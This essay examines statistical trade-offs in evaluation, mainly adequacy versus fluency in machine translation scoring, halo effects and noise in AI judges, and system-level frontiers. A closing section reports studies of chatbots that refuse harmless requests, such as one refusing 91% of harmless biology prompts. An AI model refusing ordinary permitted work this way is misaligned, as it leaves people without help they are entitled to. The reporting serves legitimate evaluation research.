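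A few complete failures could also raise the pooled correlation, because a garbled translation gets zero for both qualities. Freitag and colleagues' English–German figures imply that about one in 300 ratings of machine translations marked the translation as garbled. Suppose adequacy and fluency were uncorrelated across all the other translations, with means of 23.5 and 24.4 and standard deviations of 2.5 and 1. Adding one translation in 300 with zero for both would raise the pooled correlation from zero to about +0.39. The real standard deviations may be different, and such failures were rarer in Chinese–English, at about one in 1,000, but it would still be worth recalculating the pooled correlation without them.

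The learner translations give better evidence of a trade-off and no evidence of a reversal. By the same rough calculation, the average within-sentence correlation is about −0.1. The pooled correlation is nearly the same, at −0.085, and is significantly negative (*p* < 0.001), so the relation neither reverses nor disappears. Lim and colleagues nevertheless describe the pooled scores as uncorrelated and count this as Simpson's paradox, which they define as a relation that disappears or reverses at another level. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the paradox applied only to the WMT collection, which seems the better reading.

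They suggest that the learner scores lack a positive pooled correlation because even more of them are at the maximum, 70.6% for adequacy and 63.5% for fluency. That may be part of the reason, but nearly as many of the WMT scores are at the maximum, and the WMT data still has a clear positive correlation. The learner sentences may have varied less in difficulty.

So neither human-scored collection clearly shows the full pattern. The WMT translations have a positive pooled correlation but almost none within sentences, and the learner translations have a modest negative correlation at both levels.

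Freitag and colleagues offer a separate hint that people trade adequacy for fluency. Professional translators made fewer errors than machines in nearly every category, but they added more material that was not in the source. In English–German, human translations lost 0.067 points per segment to additions and machine translations lost 0.025, even though the human translations lost about a third as many points overall. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators add words to make a text read better.

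### Two measures that pick out different sentences

If the model's scores and the human scores measured the same trade-off, sentences with a strongly negative correlation in one set of scores should tend to have one in the other. Lim and colleagues found no such tendency. The correlation between the two sets of per-sentence correlations was 0.003 for the learner sentences and 0.022 for the WMT sentences.

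Noise explains some of this, because a correlation from about ten translations is imprecise. If the human trade-off is about equally weak in every sentence, there is also little variation for the model's scores to match. But the two measures also disagree in other ways. Less probable source sentences had slightly stronger trade-offs by the model's scores but slightly weaker ones by the human ratings. The model's adequacy and fluency scores were also no better at predicting human adequacy and fluency ratings, respectively, than log *p*(*y*|*x*), the ordinary score for a translation given its source.

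The refund sentence suggests one reason. The model gives its highest adequacy score, −5.8, to "Ich habe dir eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt", which follows the English closely. It gives one of its lowest, −17.3, to "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet", which says the same thing with a single verb. Human raters rated the second higher, at 24.2 versus 23. A literal translation makes the exact wording of the source easier to recover, so the model's score rewards literalness as well as preserved meaning. Across the eight translations, the model's adequacy scores correlate with the human ones at only about 0.18, compared with 0.70 for fluency.

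The model-based results are therefore good evidence of a trade-off between literal wording and probable wording. Lim and colleagues also argue from probability theory that the model's two scores should trade off among translations that are about equally good. Neither point makes up for the small effect in the human scores.

### Scoring the two qualities separately

Lim and colleagues propose that evaluators score adequacy and fluency separately. WMT's general competitions in 2022 and 2023 asked raters for one overall score, which combines meaning and grammar. Full MQM marking separates them but costs much more. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the quick rating scales but asking for two scores, as WMT did in 2016. Developers could then train automatic scorers such as COMET to give both scores.

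Separate scores for adequacy and fluency would let users choose a balance between them. Adequacy usually matters more in a legal text, while fluency may matter more in an informal conversation. Lim and colleagues suggest translation systems that combine *p*(*x*|*y*) and *p*(*y*) with weights tuned to the kind of text. Because the model's scores match human ratings only loosely, a developer would need to check with readers that changing the weights has the intended effect.

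Two scores are useful even without a strong trade-off within sentences, because a buyer who sees only a single score can't tell when one of two systems is better on one quality and worse on the other, as was the case for many of the pairs that Shayegh and colleagues compared.

Getting two reliable scores is harder. The raters in 2007 already had separate scales, but no clear instructions on how to use them, and they often disagreed. Training only partly solves this problem. Among the six professional translators who marked the Chinese–English data for Freitag and colleagues, the strictest deducted 1.13 points per segment for fluency and the most lenient 0.33, although all six rated similar amounts of each system's output. An evaluator who adopts the proposal should have the same person rate all the translations of a sentence, so differences in strictness don't affect the within-item correlation.

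## Checking that the trade-off is not an artefact

The way outputs are collected or scored can produce a negative within-item correlation even if the two qualities don't compete. Other features of scoring can hide a real trade-off by raising the correlation or shrinking it toward zero.

### When the total barely varies

For any two scores *U* and *V*, the covariance (Cov) depends on three variances (Var):

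*Cov(U, V) = ½ [Var(U + V) − Var(U) − Var(V)]*

The covariance of *U* and *V* is negative whenever the variance of their total is less than the sum of their separate variances. Keeping only outputs with the same total makes Var(*U* + *V*) zero, so the correlation is always −1.

Milder selection has a similar effect. Suppose two qualities are unrelated, normally distributed and equally variable. Among the half of outputs with the highest totals, the correlation between the two qualities is −0.47, and among the top tenth it is −0.71. Even if the correlation is +0.5 across all outputs, it is −0.33 among the top tenth.

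This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, the statistician who identified it in the 1940s. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) explains that it comes from holding a common effect fixed, rather than a common cause. Here the common effect is the total used to decide which outputs stay in the data.

A relation found in a selected pool may not exist outside it. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) studied sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether the second sentence follows from the first. One data set includes only pairs on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed. In that set, people disagreed somewhat more about sentences containing negation and similar constructions. In the full collections, all seven comparisons showed slightly less disagreement about such sentences, and every difference was smaller than the minimum Choi had set in advance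 for counting an effect. The selected-set and full-collection studies measured disagreement on different scales, so only the sign and rough size of their results are comparable.

### The argument from probability

Lim and colleagues' theoretical argument relies on a nearly constant total. For a source *x* and a translation *y*, Bayes' rule connects the model's adequacy score, log *p*(*x*|*y*), to its fluency score, log *p*(*y*):

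*log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)*

The last term is the same for every translation of a given source. Lim and colleagues assume that a translator chooses among a few good translations, all with nearly the highest possible *p*(*y*|*x*). The right-hand side is then roughly constant, so a translation that scores higher on one quality must score lower on the other.

They tested this in a simulation that replaced sentences with numbers drawn from a known distribution, so every probability was exact. For each source number, they generated 10,000 candidate translations and kept the 10% with the highest *p*(*y*|*x*). As the source became less probable, the within-item correlation fell from 0.920 to −0.298 and then to −0.880.

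The positive result comes from where the two scores peak in this simulation. *p*(*y*) is highest at zero, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is highest slightly beyond *x*. If the source is close to zero, the peaks nearly coincide, so the same candidates do well on both scores. If the source is unusual, the peaks are further apart, and moving between them raises one score and lowers the other. This trade-off is a real frontier, and the candidates with the highest *p*(*y*|*x*) are on or near it.

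Lim and colleagues also represented each sentence by two, four or eight numbers. Most sources then had a negative correlation even among all 10,000 candidates, although it was stronger in the top tenth. Selection therefore strengthened the trade-off in the simulation but was not its only cause.

Real translation models follow Bayes' rule only loosely. The sentence "I issued you a refund of the book" should have a single probability, but the model's other three scores imply a log *p*(*x*) of −56.5, −58.0 or −61.7, depending on which of the paper's three highlighted translations they come from. Across all eight translations, the implied values run from −49.4 to −61.7, a difference of more than 200,000-fold in probability. The model estimates each score separately, with no constraint that keeps the estimates consistent with one another.

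The sum of the two scores is not close to constant for these translations either. It varies over 18 units, a wider range than the adequacy scores have. The correlation between the two scores is still −0.92, but the probability argument can explain only part of it. Differences in length and literalness probably explain much of the rest.

In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about models trained to earn a high reward while staying close to an original model. In the ideal case, a text's log probability under the trained model equals its log probability under the original, plus a multiple of its reward, plus a constant. The average of this sum over many sampled texts settles near a fixed value, so average log probability under the original model and average reward should trade off. But each of these two averages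 also settles near a fixed value, and averages of randomly sampled groups have the same correlation as single texts. The trade-off is easier to see when a developer changes the sampling method and shifts both averages, as Tan and colleagues did with open models.

### Does selection spoil the question or define it?

A translator chooses among good candidates and never considers most of the nonsense that a wider pool would include. For someone with a fixed shortlist, the relevant correlation is the one within that shortlist, however it arose. If that correlation is −0.71, picking the most adequate candidate will usually mean accepting less fluency.

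A developer who wants to know whether training for fluency will harm adequacy is asking about outputs that don't exist yet. In the example with two unrelated qualities, the negative correlation comes entirely from the cut-off, so a better system could improve both at once. The correlation can therefore mislead the developer, even though it is relevant to the translator, who is asking only about the selected outputs.

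An evaluator can test whether a filter created the trade-off by putting back the outputs it removed and reporting the correlation at several cut-offs. If the qualities are unrelated, the correlation will rise from −0.71 towards zero as the filter loosens. But it can rise in the same way when the trade-off is real, because poor outputs tend to be poor on both qualities.

A more informative check is to generate many more candidates for each item and see whether any beats the shortlist on both qualities. If the qualities don't compete, a longer search should keep finding such candidates, but if the shortlist is already on the frontier, it will find none. This test needs reliable scores, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

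### Distortions from scoring

Scoring can distort the correlation even if the pool of outputs is a fair one.

| Distortion | Effect on the within-item correlation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Each error counts against only one quality | Lowers it | Score each quality without a shared list of errors |
| An overall impression affects both scores | Raises it | Use a different rater for each quality |
| Failed outputs get zero for both qualities | Raises it | Recalculate without them |
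| Many outputs get full marks | Shrinks it towards zero | Use harder items or a finer scale |
| Scores contain random noise | Shrinks it towards zero | Score again and measure reliability |

Suppose a rater assigns each error in a translation to either adequacy or fluency. If every translation has exactly five errors, one more adequacy error always means one fewer fluency error, so the correlation between the two counts is −1. If the rater assigns errors at random, the correlation is negative when the variance of the number of errors per translation is smaller than its mean, and positive when it is larger. A limit on errors per translation, such as the limit of five in the 2020 WMT data, reduces that variance. Assigning each error to only one category also leaves out real overlap, because a badly translated idiom can be both wrong and awkward but lowers only one score.

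Failed outputs have the opposite effect, and a single one can change the sign of an item's correlation. Across the eight refund translations, the human scores for the two qualities have a correlation of −0.76. If a ninth translation were garbled and scored zero on both, the correlation would be +0.99. An evaluator should therefore report the number of failed outputs and the correlation without them.

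### Overall impressions and AI judges

In the *halo effect*, a rater's overall impression influences scores that should be separate. Suppose two qualities have equal variance and a true correlation of −0.5, and for each output a rater adds one random amount to both scores. If that amount has half the variance of either quality, the correlation becomes zero. If it has the same variance, the correlation becomes +0.25. Only impressions that differ between outputs for the same item affect the within-item correlation.

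Early evidence suggested that AI judges had this problem badly. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of news summaries were mostly much more correlated than experts' scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style largely reflected a single underlying factor. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges that gave all their scores in one answer on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of qualities.

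A halo could hide a trade-off in text simplification, where making a text simpler often means leaving something out. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) had three experts and three small language models score 360 simplified German sentences. The correlation between simplicity and preserved meaning was 0.25 in the experts' average scores and 0.82 in the models'. Both correlations pool different source sentences, so neither is within-item, but the experts and the models scored the same texts.

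Scores for different qualities can correlate highly without a halo effect, since good writers tend to be good at several things. To account for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, took the scores that 12 AI judges gave student essays, removed the effects of essay quality and each judge's strictness, and correlated what was left across qualities. On two sets of English essays, the median correlation for the AI judges was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. For the two trained human raters, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison in the same study had given the opposite result, but it used different essays for humans and machines, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. There is currently no good evidence that these judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people.

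Having judges score each quality in a separate request helps reduce the halo. When Sunkavalli did this with six cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six.

A judge can separate two qualities and still measure one of them badly. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open models score 1,600 news summaries for one quality at a time, without the source article when scoring fluency. The models' internal activity distinguished between the qualities, but their fluency scores agreed with experts' scores less than chance would produce. Agreement was −0.42 and −0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity reached 0.56 and 0.60, so it contained relevant information that the models' scores didn't reflect. Haldar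 and colleagues suspect this was partly due to their instructions, which penalised formatting problems when all the summaries were in lower case.

Judges may also give too little weight to the instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that kept medical conversations and answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the scoring criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Verdicts changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Such a judge could be asked to rate adequacy and fluency separately and still give both much the same rating.

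Using a different AI judge for each quality is safer than using one for both, but the two judges are unlikely to be fully independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that AI judges agreed with each other more than with human labels on all seven of their test sets with graded scales. If both judges favour a certain style, that style can raise both scores. Having people score at least one of the qualities on a sample of outputs would reveal this.

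### Full marks and noise

A ceiling hides trade-offs more than it hides positive relations. If two qualities have a correlation of −0.5 and raters record only whether each output is perfect on each quality, the correlation shrinks to −0.33 when half the outputs are perfect on each. When 90% are perfect on each, as in the earlier example of ten translations with one flaw of each kind, the correlation can't be lower than −0.11 but can be as high as +1.

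Random noise shrinks positive and negative correlations alike:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of U × reliability of V)*

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not noise. A within-item correlation depends on the reliability of differences between outputs for the same item, which can be much lower than the reliability of the pooled scores. Suppose noise is 10% of the total variance and 75% of the variance lies between items. The pooled reliability is 0.9. Within items, noise accounts for 10 of the remaining 25 percentage points, so the reliability is 0.6. If both qualities have this within-item reliability, a real correlation of −0.5 will appear as −0.3.

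Scoring the same outputs again gives a first estimate of the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges changed their verdicts 13.6% of the time on average when they repeated a judgment with randomness on. Reliability also differs between qualities. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), scores for the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of dialogue had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.87, while scores for understandability were less reliable. An evaluator should therefore estimate the noise for each quality separately.

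Adding a different rater gives a better estimate of reliability than repeating the same judge, which can make the same mistake every time. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which a halo violates. The German simplification scores allow a rough check. Correcting for how much the three experts disagreed raises the correlation between their two scores from 0.25 to only about 0.33, so noise in the experts' scores can't explain the gap with the models. The same correction raises the models' correlation from 0.82 to about 1.1. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this suggests that the models' errors are not independent, as a halo would cause. It doesn't prove a halo, because the measure of agreement also counts differences in strictness, which makes the correction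 too large.

### Changing one quality on purpose

The most direct way to check a scorer is to damage one quality of a text and see whether the score for the other changes. Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit to do this. In a summary about a man who wants a tablet, writing "Better than Apple are other brands" makes the text less fluent without changing its meaning. Replacing the tablet with a smartphone makes the summary contradict the source but leaves it just as fluent. GPT-4 produced the edits, and people checked a sample. Even GPT-4 confused qualities when it scored the edited texts, although all the judges in this test are now old.

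The score for the damaged quality also has to fall, since a judge that gives every output the same mark would never confuse two qualities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both requirements. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits, and human annotators determined which edits made a claim go further. With the judges set to be similarly stable, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed after only 31.9% of those that should have. A scorer this insensitive would miss many real differences between outputs, and therefore much of any trade-off.

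Deliberately editing outputs can test the trade-off as well as test the scorer. A human or machine editor rewrites each output to read better while keeping its meaning, and separate raters score both versions without knowing which is which. If fluency rises and adequacy doesn't fall, the original output was not on the frontier. If several skilled editors try this on the best outputs and lose adequacy every time, that is stronger evidence of a trade-off than a negative correlation, because it doesn't depend on which outputs someone happened to collect.

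## Comparing whole systems by their averages

Translation systems with higher average adequacy usually have higher average fluency too. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) report a positive correlation between the two averages in each of 11 sets of expert-marked translations from WMT.

| Test set | Systems | Correlation of system averages | Adequacy's share of the variance |
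|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news, 2021 | 13 | +0.64 | 23% |
| Chinese–English news, 2021 | 13 | +0.08 | 71% |
| English–German talks, 2021 | 13 | +0.29 | 38% |
| Chinese–English talks, 2021 | 13 | +0.71 | 49% |
| English–German, 2022 | 13 | +0.62 | 93% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 14 | +0.81 | 98% |
| Hebrew–English, 2023 | 12 | +0.42 | 99% |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 15 | +0.27 | 97% |
| English–German, 2024 | 16 | +0.72 | 78% |
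| English–Spanish, 2024 | 13 | +0.55 | 97% |
| Japanese–Chinese, 2024 | 13 | +0.57 | over 99% |

The last column divides the variance of the systems' average adequacy by the sum of the variances of the two averages.

All the systems in a set translated the same texts, so these correlations probably reflect differences in general ability, as in the earlier model with ability and style terms. The four lowest figures could be due to chance, because a correlation across 13 systems has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

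The two averages should stop rising together once systems get close to the frontier, where they can no longer improve on both qualities. Flamich and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about whole systems.

### The best accuracy at each level of naturalness

Flamich and colleagues define a system's accuracy by taking a random source text with a trusted human translation, having the system translate the source, and measuring how far the result is from the intended meaning. The system's accuracy is the negative of the average distance, so higher is better.

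Naturalness ignores the sources and, as mentioned earlier, applies only to a system's output as a whole:

*naturalness = −(statistical distance between the system's outputs and texts originally written in the target language)*

A score of zero is perfect. A translation system that ignored its input and printed random English articles would produce perfectly natural text but be useless, so the two qualities are clearly distinct.

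The function *A*(*N*) is the highest accuracy that any possible system can reach with a naturalness of at least *N*. The first of the theorem's two parts is that *A*(*N*) never rises as *N* increases. Requiring more naturalness rules out some systems and adds none, so the best remaining system can't be more accurate than the previous best.

The second part is that *A*(*N*) is concave, which means that each further gain in naturalness of the same size reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This holds if the statistical distance is convex, meaning that a mixture of two systems is never further from natural text than the two systems are on average. Suppose English writers use "Hello" and "Hi" equally often. A system that always writes "Hello" and one that always writes "Hi" both depart from that pattern. If a developer tosses a coin for each greeting to choose which system translates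 it, the combined output matches the pattern, and its accuracy is the average of the two systems' accuracies. Mixing any two systems on the curve therefore gives a result on or above the straight line between them, so the curve can't fall below that line.

Neither part proves that there is a trade-off. If some system were perfect on both qualities, *A*(*N*) would be a horizontal line, which never rises and is concave. Flamich and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that no such system exists. If they are right, the curve must fall somewhere, and because it is concave, it keeps falling from there until naturalness is perfect.

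### Can naturalness be independent of the source?

Flamich and colleagues start from the most accurate system possible. It is perfectly natural only if the overall pattern of its outputs exactly matches that of the chosen natural texts. An evaluator could guarantee a match by choosing the system's own outputs as the standard. But then the standard for natural English would differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese, which they consider absurd. They therefore require a standard that doesn't depend on the source texts, and conclude that an exact match with it would be an extremely unlikely coincidence.

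This premise is reasonable for style but less so for subject matter. A flawless English translation of a German newspaper would mention Bavaria more often than an English newspaper does. A critic could use that to tell the two collections apart, so the difference counts as unnatural under the definition, even though no reader would object to any of the sentences. A system could remove the difference only by changing what the articles are about. So some of the guaranteed trade-off is just a mismatch of topics. Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by choosing natural texts from the same field, which the theory allows. Removing it completely would require texts about the same events as the sources, which would make the standard depend on the sources after all.

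In an appendix, Flamich and colleagues drop the premise and use human translations of the same sources as the standard. They prove that if sources have more than one possible human translation, no accuracy measure can guarantee that the most accurate system will match the human pattern and keep matching it when the mix of texts changes slightly. This is because average accuracy doesn't reward variety. If a system earns the top score by alternating between "Hello" and "Hi" as people do, it would earn the same score by always writing "Hello".

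Their conclusion that a trade-off exists in this case too seems right only for accuracy measures that score some acceptable translations higher than others, as most automatic measures do. If a measure gave full marks to every acceptable translation, a system that varied its wording exactly as human translators do would be perfect on both qualities, and *A*(*N*) would be flat.

The sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" better illustrates a real conflict, because neither of its two translations is perfect on both qualities. A system that wrote "female teacher" for every "Lehrerin" would use the phrase far more often than English writers do, and a system that wrote "teacher" would lose the teacher's gender. Even a more skilled system can't avoid this conflict if the sentence stands alone, but in a longer text the next sentence may refer to the teacher as "she", and then translating "Lehrerin" as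 "teacher" loses nothing. The size of the trade-off therefore depends partly on how much text the evaluator treats as one item.

The theory doesn't predict how large the trade-off is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between distant ones such as German and Japanese.

### Results from the 2024 competition

To estimate the curve for English–German, they used the method described earlier, picking the best of 1,024 machine translations of each sentence under different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The resulting curve fell and was concave, which they say verifies the theory. But this method gives a falling, concave curve for almost any scores. Suppose the two qualities were unrelated among the 1,024 candidates and normally distributed. Picking the most accurate candidate each time would, on average,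 give accuracy about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and naturalness at the mean. Picking the most natural would give the reverse. Weighting the two equally would give about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on both, and these three points form a falling, concave curve.

Flamich and colleagues point out that the curve is also too optimistic, because it uses the scores themselves to choose the best candidate for every sentence. Unsurprisingly, all the real systems in the competition fell below it. It is more informative that the systems human judges rated best were closest to the curve.

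Expert marks are a better test. Flamich and colleagues used them to plot each system's average adequacy and fluency for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Among the weaker systems, the two averages rose together. Among the best, systems with higher adequacy tended to have lower fluency, most clearly in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. One of the best systems, from the company Unbabel, led on automatic scores. Its developers had evidently tuned it for Comet, an automatic score that Flamich and colleagues class as a measure of accuracy. Experts gave it high marks for adequacy but lower ones for fluency, and human judges preferred other systems overall.

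This fits the theory, but selecting the best systems can by itself lower a correlation, as it does with single outputs. Across all 16 English–German systems in Shayegh and Kazemi's data, the correlation is +0.72. If the averages were normally distributed, keeping only the quarter with the highest totals would reduce it to about +0.23, so we wouldn't expect selection alone to reverse the sign. But a quarter of 16 is only four systems, and a sample that small would show a negative correlation by chance roughly 40% of the time.

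Flamich and colleagues also slightly overstate how closely the two qualities are opposed when they say that the two must move in opposite directions close to the curve. This is true on the falling part of the curve itself, but systems near the curve can still differ in how far below it they are, and those differences make the two averages rise together. The correlation is negative only when the systems differ more in their position along the curve than in their distance from it.

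### Which systems are in the comparison

Even when the correlation is positive, adequacy and fluency can rank many pairs of systems in opposite orders. In the five test sets from 2023 and 2024 that Shayegh and colleagues studied, they did so for 26% to 33% of pairs, with the highest share in Chinese–English. Noise probably accounts for some of these disagreements, because the count includes pairs with almost equal averages.

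When adequacy and fluency rank two systems differently, the overall human score, which adds the penalties for both kinds of error, usually ranks them in the same order as adequacy. Averaged over the five sets, it ordered 96% of pairs the same way as adequacy and 76% the same way as fluency. Where adequacy and fluency gave opposite orders, it matched adequacy in 86% of pairs. Adequacy had more influence on the order of the totals because the systems' averages varied more in adequacy (variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12).

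Adequacy scores could vary more than fluency scores because experts penalise adequacy errors more heavily, or because the systems in the competition differ more in adequacy. To separate these explanations, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's own translations. Doubling every adequacy penalty would multiply both by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems contributes to the imbalance.

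With different systems, the balance can tip the other way. In the English–German news set from 2021, adequacy accounted for only 23% of the variance, so the overall ranking would have depended mostly on fluency. (Shayegh and Kazemi's variances for 2024 differ from those of the earlier study, but adequacy varies more in both.)

The balance also affects which automatic scorers look best, since WMT judges them by how well they reproduce the overall human ranking. To even out the balance, Shayegh and colleagues made synthetic systems from the existing translations. One synthetic system got the most adequate translation of every sentence, the next got the second most adequate, and so on. They made a second group the same way, using fluency. The columns of the nine-translation table are synthetic systems of the first kind, because the third column always contains the most adequate translation.

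Replacing the real systems with synthetic ones changed the ranking of scorers. CometKiwi 22 XXL, which leans towards adequacy, fell from first to seventh of 13 in pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a scorer puts in the same order as the experts do. A version of MetricX that Shayegh and colleagues trained rose from seventh to third.

The same change raised the share of pairs on which adequacy and fluency disagreed from 26–33% to 49–71%, even though the translations were the same. If the two qualities were unrelated among translations of the same sentence, they would disagree on about half of the synthetic pairs. Four of the five sets were near that level, at 49% to 57%. Chinese–English reached 71%, which suggests that the more adequate translations of a given sentence tended to be less fluent. Among the real Chinese–English systems, adequacy and fluency had agreed on two thirds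 of pairs.

### Reweighting real systems

Shayegh and Kazemi, one of whom also led the earlier study, object to synthetic systems partly because an imbalance isn't necessarily a bias. If the translation systems that people actually use differ mostly in adequacy, a fair sample of them should too. Nobody knows the true mix, so they let the evaluator set the balance instead of trying to correct it.

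Second, synthetic systems don't behave like real ones. Regrouping a fixed set of translations can't change their total variance, so making the systems differ more from one another makes the translations within each system more alike. This distorts statistical tests that use the variation within systems to judge whether a difference between two systems is real.

Their alternative keeps the real systems but weights some more heavily than others. The evaluator chooses a target for adequacy's share of the variance, and an algorithm finds the most even set of weights that reaches it. Suppose four systems have average adequacy and fluency of (4, 6), (8, 6), (6, 5) and (6, 7). With equal weights, the variance is 2 for adequacy and 0.5 for fluency, so adequacy's share is 80%. Giving the first two systems a weight of 0.1 each and the other two 0.4 each lowers that share to 50%. The drawback is that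 the effective number of systems, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 4 to about 2.9.

To test the method, Shayegh and Kazemi took real scorers and shifted their scores towards adequacy and away from fluency by known amounts. In all 11 sets, giving adequacy a larger share made the comparison favour the scorers that leaned further towards adequacy. With moderate reweighting, the comparison could still identify scorers that agreed better with the experts. Synthetic systems generally did worse on at least one of Shayegh and Kazemi's two quality checks.

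The method can't make up for a lack of variety in the data. Nearly all the Japanese–Chinese systems differ mainly in adequacy, so a balanced comparison would have to rest on very few of them. The results also depend on which systems are included. When Shayegh and Kazemi left out one system at a time, the order of the scorers changed. The rank correlation between the resulting orders ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the test sets, where 1 means identical orders. Holding the balance constant didn't solve this problem.

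Reweighting can show how much a result depends on the mix of systems. But the balance measures only how much each quality varies, so setting it to 50% doesn't determine whether the two averages rise together.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Chatbot developers face a similar problem with refusals. They want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but safety training can make it refuse both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which sounds alarming but only means stopping a program. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, safety and helpfulness trade off.

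Comparisons across models have produced mixed results. According to *PowerBench* (2026), two earlier benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful answers. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

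The two findings rely on slightly different measures. Al Hasan and Biswas count a reply as safe if it answers a harmful request without including anything harmful, so a model can rarely refuse and still count as safe. Several of their models also gave almost no harmful answers, which leaves little variation to correlate. And the two AI judges they used often disagreed about which answers were harmful, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

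Models that are similarly strict about dangerous requests can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. On *RefusalBench*, a test of biology research prompts, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless requests range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The most cautious of these models could therefore become much more helpful while still refusing clearly dangerous requests.

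The trade-off is much easier to see within a single model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated 11 patterns from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was incomplete. In three models, strengthening any of these patterns made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until it refused nearly everything. Removing the safety pattern reduced refusals of harmless requests almost to zero, but refusals of harmful ones also fell sharply.

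These changes wouldn't be the same size in ordinary use. Joad and colleagues built their test so that the unmodified model had handled half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests correctly. Both refusal rates therefore started at 50%, much closer together than they would be on typical requests.

The trade-off also holds only over part of the range of steering strengths. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stronger steering at first made two small Qwen3 models refuse more unsafe requests. These refusals peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell nearly to zero as the steering disrupted the models' reasoning. Refusals of safe requests also rose with strength, reaching about 52% for the larger model on XSTest. Past the peak, stronger steering would reduce safety without necessarily restoring helpfulness. A single correlation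 across all the settings would mix results from before and after the peak.

A simple model shows why safety and helpfulness can be related differently across systems than within one. Suppose a system gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above a threshold. If harmful requests score two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, and the threshold is halfway between, the system refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises these rates to 98% and 50%. A better system, whose scores separate the two groups by four standard deviations, can refuse 98% of harmful requests and only 2% of harmless ones. Changing the threshold always trades safety against helpfulness, while better separation improves both. Systems differ in both threshold and separation, so the correlation between safety and helpfulness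 across systems can be positive, negative or close to zero.

### Plotting the averages

An evaluator comparing systems on a shared set of items should first plot each system as a point, with its average score for one quality on the x-axis and its average for the other on the y-axis. Resampling the items, as for a within-item correlation, shows how precise each point's position is.

The evaluator then marks the frontier, which is the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on both qualities. Al Hasan and Biswas give these results for five models on OR-Bench. Lower is better in both columns, so an evaluator would plot 100% minus each figure to make higher better.

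| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon form the frontier. Llama and Airavata are worse than Qwen on both measures, so a buyer who cares only about these measures has no reason to pick either. Qwen refuses about half a percentage point more harmless requests than DeepSeek, but its rate of harmful answers is nearly 30 points lower. Falcon refuses almost nine points more harmless requests than Qwen and eliminates only the last 0.16 points of harmful answers. The frontier describes only these five models, and a new model could beat all of them.

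The evaluator should then repeat the analysis among systems of similar ability. Across the five models, the correlation between the two kinds of failure is −0.04. Without Airavata, which does badly on both, it is −0.60, so among the other four, models that refuse fewer harmless requests tend to give more harmful answers. Four models are far too few to establish a trade-off, but the change shows how one weak system can hide a negative relation among the rest.

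It is best to choose the similar systems before looking at the results, using something other than the two scores, such as model size or performance on an unrelated test. Otherwise, the selection itself can lower the correlation. Leaving out each system in turn shows whether the result depends on any one of them.

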